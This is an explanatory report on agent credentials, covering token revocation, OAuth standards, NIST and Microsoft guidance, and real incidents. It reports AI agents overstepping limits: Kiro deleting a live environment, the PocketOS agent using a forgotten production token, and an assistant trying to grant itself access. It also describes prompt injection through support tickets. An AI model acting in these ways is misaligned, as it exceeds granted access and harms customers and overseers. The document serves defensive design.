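Railway itself suffered a similar loss in October 2026. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that an intruder stole a credential meant for tasks such as uploading packaged programs, but one of Railway's internal systems accepted it as a trusted client. Like Crane's token, the credential worked well beyond its purpose. It gave the intruder a copy of Railway's source code, which helped them reach a second credential that could decrypt customers' stored secrets. The theft affected up to about 100,000 workspaces, and attackers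 ran up an estimated US$740,000 in charges on stolen keys for AI services. A 48-hour delay on deletions didn't help, because the intruder only needed to copy the secrets. Railway had to revoke credentials instead, and *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) says that it invalidated API and project tokens created before the breach.

A delay therefore reduces the need for narrow scope when the worst an agent can do is delete something the provider can restore, but not when the agent has permission to read secrets, send messages or spend money.

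### Inherited permission: the Kiro outage

PocketOS's agent used a credential it found, while an agent at Amazon apparently did similar damage with permissions it got from the engineer using it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report from February 2026, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's AI coding tool Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The newspaper reported that AWS treated such tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

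Amazon disputed this account in a public reply. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and wrote that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless the user configures it otherwise.

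The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The published evidence does not settle the matter, since it consists of accounts from anonymous employees and statements from the company that sells the tool.

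The two accounts of the December outage differ less on permissions than Amazon's tone suggests. Both describe an agent working with an engineer's access, and Amazon itself says this access was too broad. An engineer could have deleted the same environment by hand, as Amazon says, but the agent may still have mattered, because an engineer with the same role might never have thought of deleting a live system to solve the problem. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the published statements give no error rates for work done with or without them.

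The two incidents need different fixes. PocketOS had to get a forgotten token out of the agent's reach, whereas AWS needed to stop the tool from inheriting an engineer's whole role, for instance by giving Kiro a narrower role of its own. Amazon says it responded with safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This puts a second person between an engineer's agent and a live system, if the agent has to go through the review. A similar rule would probably not have saved the PocketOS database, because nobody there knew that the agent had production access.

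## How an OAuth token expires and is revoked

Salesloft, Salesforce and Railway all revoked tokens to contain a breach. How quickly revocation stops a thief depends on how the service receiving the token checks it. In one common OAuth design, an access token keeps working after its issuer revokes it, until it expires.

### One grant, from consent to revocation

Suppose the furniture shop moves its customer records to a hosted service, retires the old database key and connects the support agent through OAuth. The connection involves two servers. The issuer, which OAuth calls the authorization server, hands out tokens. The receiving service, or resource server, holds the records and accepts or rejects each call. One company may run both, but they are usually separate programs with separate data.

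At 9:00 the shop's manager opens the issuer's consent page, logs in and allows the agent to read and edit customers' addresses. The issuer records this grant and sends her browser back with a one-time code. The agent's software exchanges the code for an access token that lasts an hour and a refresh token that lasts 30 days. When a customer writes that she has moved, the agent sends the access token with its request, and the receiving service checks the token and changes the address. At 10:00 the access token expires, so the software sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token, valid until 11:00. At 10:20 the manager notices odd edits and revokes the grant on the issuer's website.

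Whether the agent can still edit addresses at 10:30 depends on the kind of access token it holds. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two. A handle is a string that points to data held by the issuer. The receiving service must check it with the issuer on every call, so a check at 10:30 would show that the grant had ended. A self-contained token carries the agent's identity, its scope, the expiry time and the intended service, all under the issuer's digital signature. The receiving service already has the issuer's public key, so it can verify the signature without contacting the issuer.

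If the token is self-contained, the manager's revocation changes only the issuer's records. The receiving service gets no notice of the revocation. The token's signature is still correct and its expiry time is still 11:00, so the service accepts it for another 40 minutes. The issuer can refuse the next renewal, but it can't alter a copy that the agent already holds. It also has no record of what the agent does with the token, because those calls go straight to the receiving service.

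Designers use signed tokens for the sake of scale, even though they are hard to revoke. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares them with central session records. Session records are easier to revoke, but engineers have long considered them too slow for large, distributed systems, and they rarely work between organisations. Signed tokens suit services that handle large volumes of automated calls, but the difficulty of revoking them makes them somewhat less secure.

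### Revoking a token and asking about it

RFC 7009, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, is the OAuth standard for revocation. To revoke a token, a program sends it to a designated address at the issuer, along with the program's own credentials. The issuer checks that it gave the token to that program, then invalidates the token. Every issuer that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. If a program revokes a refresh token, the issuer should also revoke the access tokens from the same grant, if it supports revoking access tokens. An issuer that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token active, so a program that wants to give up its access should revoke the refresh token.

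The standard is mainly for revoking tokens that are no longer needed, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an app. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that it is not generally intended to counter token theft. It could work quite well at the end of an agent's task, since the shop's software could revoke its tokens when it closes a ticket. But the program has to send the revocation request, and an agent that has crashed or no longer has an owner may never do so.

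The issuer reports success both when it revokes a token and when the token it receives is already invalid. This is sensible for a program that retries after a lost connection. But a clean-up script that mistakenly cut off the last few characters of each token would also get a success message, while the real tokens kept working. Anyone writing such a script should try the full token afterwards and confirm that the receiving service refuses it.

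RFC 7662 defines introspection, which lets a service that receives a token check with the issuer whether it is still active. The issuer returns yes or no and can add details such as the token's scope and expiry time. If the shop's record service checked on every call, the manager's revocation at 10:20 would take effect on the next call. Each call would then have to wait for a second network request, and every call would fail if the issuer went down. A service can instead cache each response for a minute, but a revoked token may then work for up to a minute longer.

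Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, favor checking whether a token has been revoked. They call revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" for a token that the receiver validates entirely offline, and think the extra delay from checking is acceptable in most cases. They report no measurements of the delay, but a few more milliseconds would hardly be noticeable for an agent that already waits seconds for its model between calls.

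### Sending the news to many services

An agent may use dozens of services, and it would be wasteful for all of them to keep checking every token with the issuer. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has published a Shared Signals Framework in which an issuer sends its partners a signed message when something changes, such as when a session ends. The issuer can push the message or let partners collect it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend considering such a scheme, and add that its value depends on whether the messages are prompt and accurate.

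RFC 7009 ends one grant at a time and requires the token itself, which an administrator dealing with a stolen laptop doesn't have. A draft called Global Token Revocation lets a company's login system name a person or program and ask an issuer to end all of that subject's tokens. This would work well for an agent with its own identity, but if the shop's agent runs under the manager's identity, the same request also ends the manager's tokens.

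Neither scheme guarantees that the services enforcing access have acted on the revocation. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages. The issuer records it, queues a message, and gets an acknowledgement from a receiver, which then stores the message. Next, every gateway that guards a tool must start refusing calls. In the last stage, no forbidden change can be found in the files or databases behind those gateways. Administrators often see only the early stages. Liu and colleagues point out that the Global Token Revocation draft lets an issuer report completion, but the report covers the issuer's own work and requires nothing from the gateways.

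To test the gap, the researchers set up 16 machines on Amazon's cloud, including eight gateways guarding a file store and a database. Two receivers passed on revocations to four gateways each. The researchers ended a login session in Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server, and blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver acknowledged the message and stored it, so Keycloak correctly recorded a successful delivery. But the revocation didn't reach the four gateways, and they let through every call they received, 112 of the 225 in each round. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second full run on fresh machines. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

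The figure of 112 calls follows from the set-up, because the researchers had assigned that many to the blocked gateways. The experiment therefore does not measure how often such faults happen. It does show that the issuer can return a success message while half of the gateways are still open.

Liu and colleagues also tried this with a live agent, running the small model GPT-4.1 mini on ten file and database tasks. They revoked its access just after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When it didn't, the agent made 344 more calls, which all went through and resulted in 145 changes. These totals don't measure how much worse a failed revocation is, because agents often give up after a refusal and so make fewer calls. The agent also performed poorly, completing only 4 of 60 tasks. Still,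 it kept working when the revocation didn't reach the gateways, since a change in the issuer's records alone gives an agent no reason to stop.

A gateway could refuse calls whenever it has received nothing from the issuer for, say, two minutes. This limits the delay in enforcing a revocation, but a brief network fault then stops every agent behind the gateway. A gateway that keeps accepting calls during a fault relies on the token's expiry time to end access. Even immediate revocation does not undo work that a service has already accepted, which matters when an organisation decommissions an agent (discussed later).

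### Making a token less useful to a thief

All the tokens so far have been bearer tokens, so a copy works as well as the original. RFC 9449, "Demonstrating Proof of Possession" (DPoP), ties a token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software creates the pair and sends the public key to the issuer, which links the token to it. With each call, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the request's address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving service refuses the call if the signature doesn't match. A thief who finds the token in a log file or a support ticket can't produce that signature.

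NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about agents and identity, recommends DPoP to mitigate many kinds of token theft. DPoP works well for tokens that leak through configuration files and logs, provided the private key is not in the same file. The receiving service must also support it, so the shop can't adopt it alone.

RFC 9396, on rich authorization requests, narrows what a token permits. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "customers.write", which covers every customer. With a rich request, the agent's software can ask for permission to change the address on one customer's record, and the issuer can show the manager that exact request. The standard supplies only the format, so the record service still has to define the permissions it recognises and enforce them. The standard would not force a provider to separate permission to change a domain from permission to delete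 a database.

A request this narrow also has to be made again for each ticket. South (2025) expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to approve them reflexively (*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation). The shop would do better to have the issuer approve a request automatically when the ticketing system shows an open ticket from that customer.

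RFC 8693 covers delegation through token exchange. When the support agent starts a sub-agent to handle a German ticket, it can trade its own token for one with a smaller scope. The new token can name both the manager whose permission is being used and, in a field called "act", the sub-agent using it. South recommends this field because services today often log an agent's call as if the user had made it.

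Exchanging one token for another does not create a lasting link between them. The standard leaves it to each system whether revoking the first token also ends the second. If the shop's issuer has no such rule, the manager can cut off the support agent at 10:20 while the sub-agent continues until its own token expires. Subramanian and Sengupta propose that each service follow the chain of delegation back to its start and refuse the call if anyone along it has withdrawn permission. In their example, a user gives a travel agent $5,000 to plan a holiday, and the agent passes $1,500 of it to a second agent for flights. The user can stop both agents by revoking the first permission. The scheme is only a proposal, and every service would need to look up every link in the chain.

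When an agent works through an MCP server, the agent's token gives it access only to the server, which uses a separate credential to reach GitHub or Salesforce. South describes that second step as not yet fully standardised and often dependent on custom code. Revoking the agent's token ends its access to the server, but the server can still access the customer's data until someone revokes that access too.

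### What NIST advises on lifetimes

Two NIST documents give numbers, but for different things. The *Recommendation for Key Management*, SP 800-57, covers cryptographic keys. Its 2020 revision suggests using a private signing key for one to three years, or less if the key is more exposed. An API key, like the one the shop's developer pasted into her file, is really a long password. SP 800-57 does not set a lifetime for API keys or OAuth tokens, so an organisation that cites it to justify keeping an agent's API key for two years is misapplying it.

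The more relevant document is IR 8587, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid drafted. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026 and announced the final version on 15 September (NIST, 2026). NIST wrote the report with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for federal agencies and their cloud providers. The guidance covers access by applications and automated services as well as people, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026).

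The draft advises that access tokens last no more than an hour, and less for riskier resources. Galluzzo and Regenscheid admit that a single figure is very hard to set because it depends on a system's other protections. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* that the final guidance, which is voluntary, keeps the one-hour limit and applies it to AI agents' signed tokens. The hour is best treated as a reasonable ceiling, since neither version derives it from data on token thefts.

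The advice on signing keys changed more. An issuer signs every token with such a key, so a thief who steals the key can make new tokens, and revoking individual tokens does not stop the thief. Galluzzo and Regenscheid cite an attack in which foreign intruders used a stolen commercial key to forge tokens and take more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. Their draft recommended replacing a key after 30 days if a cloud provider used it for several customers, three months if it served one customer, and a year if an agency ran the system itself. By Mascellino's account, the final version sets 90 days for high-impact systems and a year for others.

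NIST has not found a way around the problem of access tokens that keep working until they expire, even after access is revoked. In its draft guidance, NIST calls it "extremely complicated if not technically impossible" to cut off all of a user's access tokens in a system of self-contained tokens. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the final version also accepts that system-wide revocation is not always possible where services check tokens without a central server. The draft's main remedy is to give access tokens short lifetimes and refuse to renew them.

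The draft ties a person's refresh token renewals to how often she must log in again. An agent doesn't log in again, and the draft gives no maximum for programs. Instead, it recommends extra protections, such as detecting misuse, registering the device and, where possible, binding the token to a key.

### How long a thief can use a stolen token

The length of the exposure follows from four times, measured in the same unit:

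- *r*, the validity the token has left when the thief takes it
- *d*, the time until someone detects the theft and revokes the token
- *p*, the delay before the revocation reaches the place where the receiving service looks it up
- *c*, the longest interval between two such checks

The receiving service refuses the token at its first check after the news arrives, which happens no later than *d* + *p* + *c* after the theft. It also refuses the token after *r*, whether or not anyone has noticed anything. The thief therefore has at most

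**min(*r*, *d* + *p* + *c*)**

If a service never checks for revocation, *c* is infinite and only *r* is left. A blocked message, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, makes *p* infinite for as long as the fault lasts, which also leaves only *r*.

Suppose a thief makes two calls a second with a token stolen from the shop's agent, and the record service never checks for revocation. A 60-minute token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average, enough for 3,600 calls, while a 5-minute token has two and a half minutes left, enough for 300. The shorter lifetime means more work for the issuer. If 1,000 agents work around the clock, it must issue 12,000 tokens an hour instead of 1,000.

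The table adds two cases with revocation checks. Both assume that someone detects the theft and revokes the token after ten minutes, that the issuer's records update immediately, and that each agent makes two calls per second.

| Set-up | Average exposure | Calls by the thief | Load on the issuer per hour, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no check | 30 minutes | 3,600 | 1,000 tokens |
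| 5-minute token, no check | 2.5 minutes | 300 | 12,000 tokens |
| 60-minute token, check every minute | Up to about 10 minutes | About 1,200 | 1,000 tokens and 60,000 checks |
| 60-minute token, check on every call | About 9 minutes | About 1,100 | 1,000 tokens and 7.2 million checks |

Short-lived tokens limit the thief more than revocation checks do here, because a 5-minute token expires before the ten minutes it takes to revoke it. They also create much less load. Checking on every call instead of once a minute blocks only about 100 more of the thief's calls. Checks would help far more if an automatic alarm revoked tokens within seconds, or if the tokens lasted for days.

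If 1,000 agents use 5-minute tokens, the issuer has to supply 12,000 tokens an hour, or between three and four a second, which is a light load for a server. The agents' greater dependence on the issuer is probably a bigger problem. If the issuer fails for five minutes, all 1,000 agents will need a new token during the outage, compared with about 83 if the tokens lasted 60 minutes.

The averages also apply only if the thief steals the token at a random point in its lifetime. A thief who can watch where the agent keeps its tokens will take a fresh one, which doubles the figures to 7,200 and 600. The number of calls doesn't measure harm either, since a single call destroyed the PocketOS volume.

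### If the thief can renew

The calculation's larger weakness is that it assumes the thief has only an access token, whereas the Drift intruders also had refresh tokens. For a thief with a refresh token, *r* is how long the thief can keep renewing access. The shop's refresh token lasts 30 days, so *r* averages 15 days, or about 2.6 million calls at two a second, whether the access token lasts 60 minutes or five. Some issuers restart the 30 days at every renewal, in which case *r* has no limit.

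The one remaining advantage of short access tokens is that the thief has to keep returning to the issuer for new ones, and the issuer can end the theft by refusing. Galluzzo and Regenscheid point out that a provider therefore doesn't have to make every access token revocable. If the shop detects the theft after ten minutes, the thief is shut out within 15 minutes of the theft with 5-minute tokens and within 70 with 60-minute tokens. If detection takes 12 days, as with Drift, the shorter tokens still reduce that limit by only 55 minutes, which matters little after 12 days of access.

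An issuer can detect a stolen refresh token sooner by replacing the token at every renewal. If a thief renews first, the agent's software will later present the old token, and the issuer can conclude that two parties hold copies and end the grant. This works only if the agent is still running, because an abandoned agent will never present the old token.

Binding renewal to a key is a stronger defence. With DPoP, an issuer can require the agent's private key for every renewal as well as every call, and some programs must already prove their identity with a secret when they renew. A thief who copied only the tokens then can't use them, so *r* is effectively zero. But if a company stores its tokens and keys in the same database, a thief can copy both in one break-in. Special hardware can prevent a key from being copied, so an intruder must stay on the agent's machine to use it.

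An issuer could also renew a token only while the agent's task is still open. Before extending the shop's agent's access by another five minutes, it would check in the ticketing system that the ticket was still open. Access would then end with the work even if nobody remembered to revoke it, so this would deal with stale permission as well as theft. OAuth has no standard way of doing this, so the shop would have to build the connection. The issuer must check the ticketing system directly rather than rely on the agent's software, because an intruder who controls that software could falsely report that the task is still running. The check must also be for a particular ticket, because a support agent almost always has some ticket open, and checking for any open ticket would rarely block a renewal.

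The simplest defense is a fixed end time that no renewal can extend. An end time eight hours after consent limits the thief to 57,600 calls, even if every other protection fails. But long tasks may stop halfway and, as with a daily limit on Drift's access, somebody has to start a new grant each working day. A separate program can do this, but it needs its own standing credential, which the shop then has to guard instead. This can still be worthwhile, because the program doesn't have to read customers' emails and is therefore much harder to mislead.

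All of these defences weaken if an intruder controls the machine or software that runs the agent. The intruder can then make calls with the right key, during a real task and before the end date, and neither the issuer nor the receiving service can tell them from the agent's own. Prompt injection can have much the same effect without a break-in, since the agent itself makes the calls.

Subramanian and Sengupta propose keeping keys in a "wallet", a separate process that signs requests for the agent but never reveals the keys to the model. Hidden instructions in a ticket then could not make the agent email its keys to an outsider. They could still lead the agent to ask the wallet to sign a harmful request, which the wallet would reject only if its rules covered that case. If the wallet runs on the same machine as the agent, an intruder with full control of that machine may also be able to bypass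 it.

The shop can limit the damage by keeping the refresh token off the agent's machine. A separate service would hold it and give the agent one 5-minute access token at a time, restricted to the customer whose ticket is open. An intruder on the agent's machine could receive and misuse each new access token until someone noticed, but could reach only the customers whose tickets came up during that time. After losing access to the machine, the intruder would have no refresh token for getting new ones.

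## Accounts for agents: NIST's controls and Microsoft's guidance

Revoking a token does not close the account behind it. An account is a system's lasting record of a person or program, to which administrators attach permissions and credentials. While the support agent's account stays open, the agent's software can usually log in again and get new tokens, even if each token is short-lived. Organisations normally open, change and close accounts when employees join, change jobs and leave, but an agent does not join, change jobs or leave.

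### NIST's account controls and what triggers them

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies apply to their systems and many companies use voluntarily. Four of its controls cover most of an account's life. AC-2 requires an organisation to assign account managers, approve each account before creating it, review accounts periodically, and disable or remove those it no longer needs. AC-6 requires least privilege for users and for programs acting on their behalf. IA-5 requires the organisation to protect passwords, keys and other proofs of identity, and to replace them at set times or after certain events. PS-4 requires it to end a person's access and revoke their credentials when their employment ends.

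The catalogue leaves most of the numbers to the organisation, such as how often to review accounts and after how many days of inactivity to disable them. Suppose the shop has chosen its numbers and applies the four controls to the support agent's service account.

| Rule | Usual trigger for an employee | Trigger for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the account (AC-2) | A manager's request for a new starter | The launch, if the developer has to ask anyone |
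| Limit access to assigned tasks (AC-6) | A change of job | None; new tools arrive without a change of job |
| Review the account (AC-2) | A date in the calendar | The same date |
| Disable the account when unused (AC-2) | Some weeks without a login | None; the agent logs in every few minutes |
| Replace credentials (IA-5) | A set date, a suspected theft, or a departure from a shared account | The same, if the shop counts the agent's key as shared with its developer |
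| End access on departure (PS-4) | The personnel department's record | None; the agent never resigns |

A review schedule works as well for an agent as for a person, but it only prompts the reviewer to look. If she finds an active account, a working key and no record of what the agent is for, she has little reason to change anything.

The shop could measure inactivity for each permission instead of for the whole account. If an agent logs in all day but hasn't exported the customer table for 90 days, the shop could withdraw its permission to export that table. The agent may still need a permission it rarely uses, so this check suits a shop that can restore permissions quickly.

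AC-2 itself partly supplies the missing trigger for departure. For systems of moderate or high impact, NIST's baseline adds a requirement to disable accounts that are no longer associated with an individual. If the shop has recorded the developer as the agent's owner, her resignation should prompt a review of the agent's account as well as her own. Disabling the agent on her last day would leave customers without answers, so the shop would do better to find a new owner before then and suspend the agent if nobody accepts it by a deadline. The new owner should confirm what the agent does and what it can access, because the configuration file has no comments explaining it.

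AC-2 also requires that account managers be notified when an account is no longer needed. For an agent, the shop has to decide in advance which events should trigger that notice. These might include a change of ticketing system, the end of the shop's contract with the model's provider, or a decision to return tickets to human staff. An end date for the account would cover events the list missed. If the account is suspended after six months unless its owner renews it, a forgotten agent will stop, but so will a useful one if its owner is on holiday and misses the renewal.

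None of this can begin until someone knows that the agent exists. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, points out in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that a developer can create, change or delete an agent inside an application without involving the central system that manages accounts. Sequretek has a commercial interest in the problem, but the shop's own agent began in much the same way.

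### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, has started to work out how existing identity standards apply to agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, that consists mostly of questions. They asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, how to issue, update and revoke its keys, and whether the information that identifies it should be fixed or last only for a task.

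An agent that gains a new tool may combine the tool's data with data it could already access, and the result may be more sensitive than either source. Booth and colleagues also asked how to judge that sensitivity, and whether the agent's user is entitled to see the combined answer. Reviewers who approve tools one at a time would miss the risk of combining them.

The standards they propose to try include SCIM, which lets one system create, update and remove accounts in many others. With SCIM, the shop could close the agent's accounts in the ticketing, records and email systems from one place, if all three support it. That would make retirement quicker, but the shop would still need something to trigger it.

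The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk announcement (Galluzzo, 2026). In a blog post about its comments on the paper, SpruceID, a digital identity software company, says an agent that needs more permission should send a request to a human approver or another authorised agent. It wants each request to make sense to someone who has not followed the task. That would help the shop's reviewer, who might otherwise see only the name of a database operation.

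NIST also collected comments on securing agents through a separate request. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others as supporting unique credentials for each agent, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. It also reports a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies sell identity products, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that agents need their own identities.

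In August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST named five poor practices, drawing on comments on the concept paper and talks with industry:

- People share their own credentials with agents.
- Developers give agents keys and tokens that last for a long time.
- Agents get broad access.
- Agents run on a user's computer under her local account.
- Organisations rely too heavily on a person to approve what an agent does.

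The shop has had at least three of these problems. Fisher and Galluzzo regard them as old identity management issues and think existing standards already allow much better practice. They also warn that an agent with strictly limited permissions may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

Besides reviewer fatigue, Fisher and Galluzzo point out that asking for human input could expose credentials. MCP lets a tool ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. This is useful when an instruction is unclear, but a tool could also ask for the user's password, and an agent that received it could then act as the user. The protocol's documentation warns developers not to request sensitive information this way. Fisher and Galluzzo concede that consumers will keep sharing credentials until the secure method is also the easy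 one.

NIST followed the post on 27 October with ten principles, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and call for a record of its actions that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten.

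FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the NCCoE outlined the project's next product, a demonstration in which agents work in software development and operations. A practice guide with build details is to follow. Until then, organisations have NIST's principles but no design that NIST has built and tested.

The project's page is now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", replacing "AI". Biometric Update attributes the change to a September 2026 executive order that prescribed the term for federal agencies. The project still covers ordinary software agents, and the concept paper still has its old title, so anyone searching for NIST's documents needs to use both terms.

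### Microsoft's guidance applied to the shop

In July 2026, Microsoft published guidance that turns many of the same ideas into a design. Microsoft sells identity software that provides the kind of control it recommends, including a product for agents called Entra Agent ID. The guidance is useful as a worked design, but it contains no test results, and Microsoft claims only that properly configured controls are "intended to help reduce" the impact of an agent's actions.

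Microsoft's guidance starts by giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and a written purpose. The shop might write that its agent "answers customers' tickets and keeps their contact details correct". A reviewer can then compare the agent's permissions with that purpose. Permission to export the customer table for the marketing team doesn't fit, so either the permission or the purpose has to change.

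In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests basing an agent's identity on whether it works for the business or for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works across all customers and belongs to no single employee, so it should act only as itself. An agent that changes infrastructure for an engineer should carry the engineer's identity alongside its own, and should be able to do only what both are permitted to do. The logs then show both identities.

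Under Thakker's rule, Kiro could have used an AWS engineer's whole role only if someone had given Kiro equally broad permissions. The rule therefore helps only if an administrator chooses a narrow role for the agent, and Microsoft describes how that choice tends to go wrong. A team gives an agent broad read access because this is quick and the agent only has to look for faults. Later the team wants the agent to repair the faults too, so it adds broad write access and never revisits the design.

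Microsoft recommends building roles around small tasks, with separate roles for reading and writing, and requiring extra approval for deletions, exports and permission changes. It also advises organisations to assess an agent's roles in combination. At the shop, a reviewer might reasonably approve permission to read every customer record and, separately, permission to email any address, because the job ordinarily involves both tasks. But an agent with both permissions can leak the entire customer list.

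The guidance calls for fresh approval whenever an agent's work changes materially, but does not define "materially". For the shop, material changes should include a new tool, a new data source, a new way to send information outside the company, and write access for an existing tool. A different model may warrant new tests even if its permissions stay the same, because it may make different tool calls.

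The shop needs a way to enforce this rule, because the tool that adds store credit works with the agent's existing key, so nobody has to request access. Microsoft recommends giving an agent only a fixed list of approved tools. If the agent's software loads only those tools, the colleague who builds the store-credit tool has to get it approved before it works. An agent that can install its own skills or change its own code could get around the list, so the shop would have to keep the list outside the agent's control. Microsoft also recommends that every service behind the tools check the agent's permission again on each call. The record service would then reject a forbidden change even if the agent's software had allowed it.

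### A lasting identity with permission for one task

Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every task. The agent keeps one identity, so that its owner, purpose and history stay attached to it, and the time limits apply to its roles and tokens. The shop could divide the agent's work like this:

| Role | What it permits | When the agent holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Read the support queue | Always |
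| Record reader | Read one customer's record | While that customer's ticket is open |
| Reply sender | Email the address on the ticket | While the ticket is open |
| Address editor | Change that customer's address | For one change, while the ticket is open |
| Record merger | Merge two records and delete the duplicate | For one merge, after a member of staff approves |

Only the first role gives standing access. When a customer writes that she has moved, a separate program checks that her ticket is open and activates the next three roles for her record. When the ticket closes, those roles end and the agent goes back to reading the queue. A ticket with hidden instructions could still make the agent reply to the attacker who wrote it, but the reply could include only what the agent can read at that moment, which excludes the full customer list.

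The two single-use roles restrict the agent more than a short time limit would, since even a five-minute permission could let it change records hundreds of times. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a single-use permission for an employee, Emily, who wants to view a dashboard. She confirms exactly what the agent will submit. The system then records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. It accepts a matching request once. If the reply gets lost and the agent tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. An unused permission expires.

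The article gives a first-hand account of a test in which someone told an assistant that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant was supposed to file access requests, but it tried to grant the access directly. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why an agent must not be able to reach the program that grants its roles. The same applies to approvals, as Crane argued after the PocketOS deletion.

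Some outside services accept only a permanent API key, so the agent's permission there can't expire with the task. Thakker recommends keeping such a key in a proxy, a program between the agent and the service that adds the key to each request. Like the wallet that Subramanian and Sengupta propose, a proxy hides the key from the agent but may still act on a misled agent's request. It has to check which agent is calling, which operations that agent may perform and which addresses it may contact. If several agents share the key, the service's own logs will show them as one caller.

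### Suspending an agent and retiring it

An agent's account needs more states than on and off. ABT Labs proposes a registry that records each agent's owner, its permitted systems and tools, and whether it is active, suspended or decommissioned. An agent without an entry gets no credentials. An organization that added an earlier state for agents awaiting approval would have four states.

| State | What the agent can do | Its credentials | How it leaves this state |
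|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | Nothing yet | None | Someone approves its purpose, owner and roles |
| Active | Whatever its current roles permit | Valid and renewable | The owner suspends or retires it |
| Suspended | Nothing | Revoked, with new ones refused | The owner restores or retires it after a review |
| Retired | Nothing | Revoked for good | It doesn't; a successor gets a new identity |

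Suspending an account differs from revoking a session, which is a single period of access that begins with a login. If the manager revokes only the agent's session at 10:20, the agent can log in again at 10:21 with the secret it still holds. To shut the agent out, she has to block the account before revoking its tokens, because otherwise the agent may get a new token between the two steps. Even then, a self-contained token may keep working until it expires.

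After an incident, suspending the agent's account is usually better than deleting it immediately. Suspension stops new logins just as well and keeps the evidence. If the manager deleted the account, she might lose the list of roles that shows what the agent could reach, and log entries might refer to an identity that no longer exists. She also couldn't undo the deletion if the odd edits turned out to be correct. Once the investigation is over, the shop can retire the agent and keep its registry entry, so that nobody gives the old name to a new agent and confuses their histories.

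Microsoft recommends practising these steps before an incident, including disabling the agent's identity, replacing its credentials and reversing its changes. The shop could suspend its agent at a quiet time and measure how long the ticketing, records and email systems each take to start refusing its calls. The drill would also reveal the sub-agent that still uses a copy of the key. Microsoft warns that secrets shared between agents make revocation "slow and incomplete".

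Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends that temporary agents expire automatically and that long-lived ones regularly justify their access. It also argues that permissions should be revocable in real time, "not reviewed quarterly". An organisation needs both real-time revocation and reviews, because fast revocation is useful once someone knows that a permission is stale, and a review is one of the few ways to find out.

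### Guidance from national cyber agencies

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has issued guidance on agentic AI with similar rules. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post by Permit.io, reports that each agent should have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys or certificates. It also reports that short-lived credentials should replace long-lived secrets, and that high-impact or privileged actions should use credentials issued just in time. Permit.io sells access-control software, so its emphasis may differ from the NSA's.

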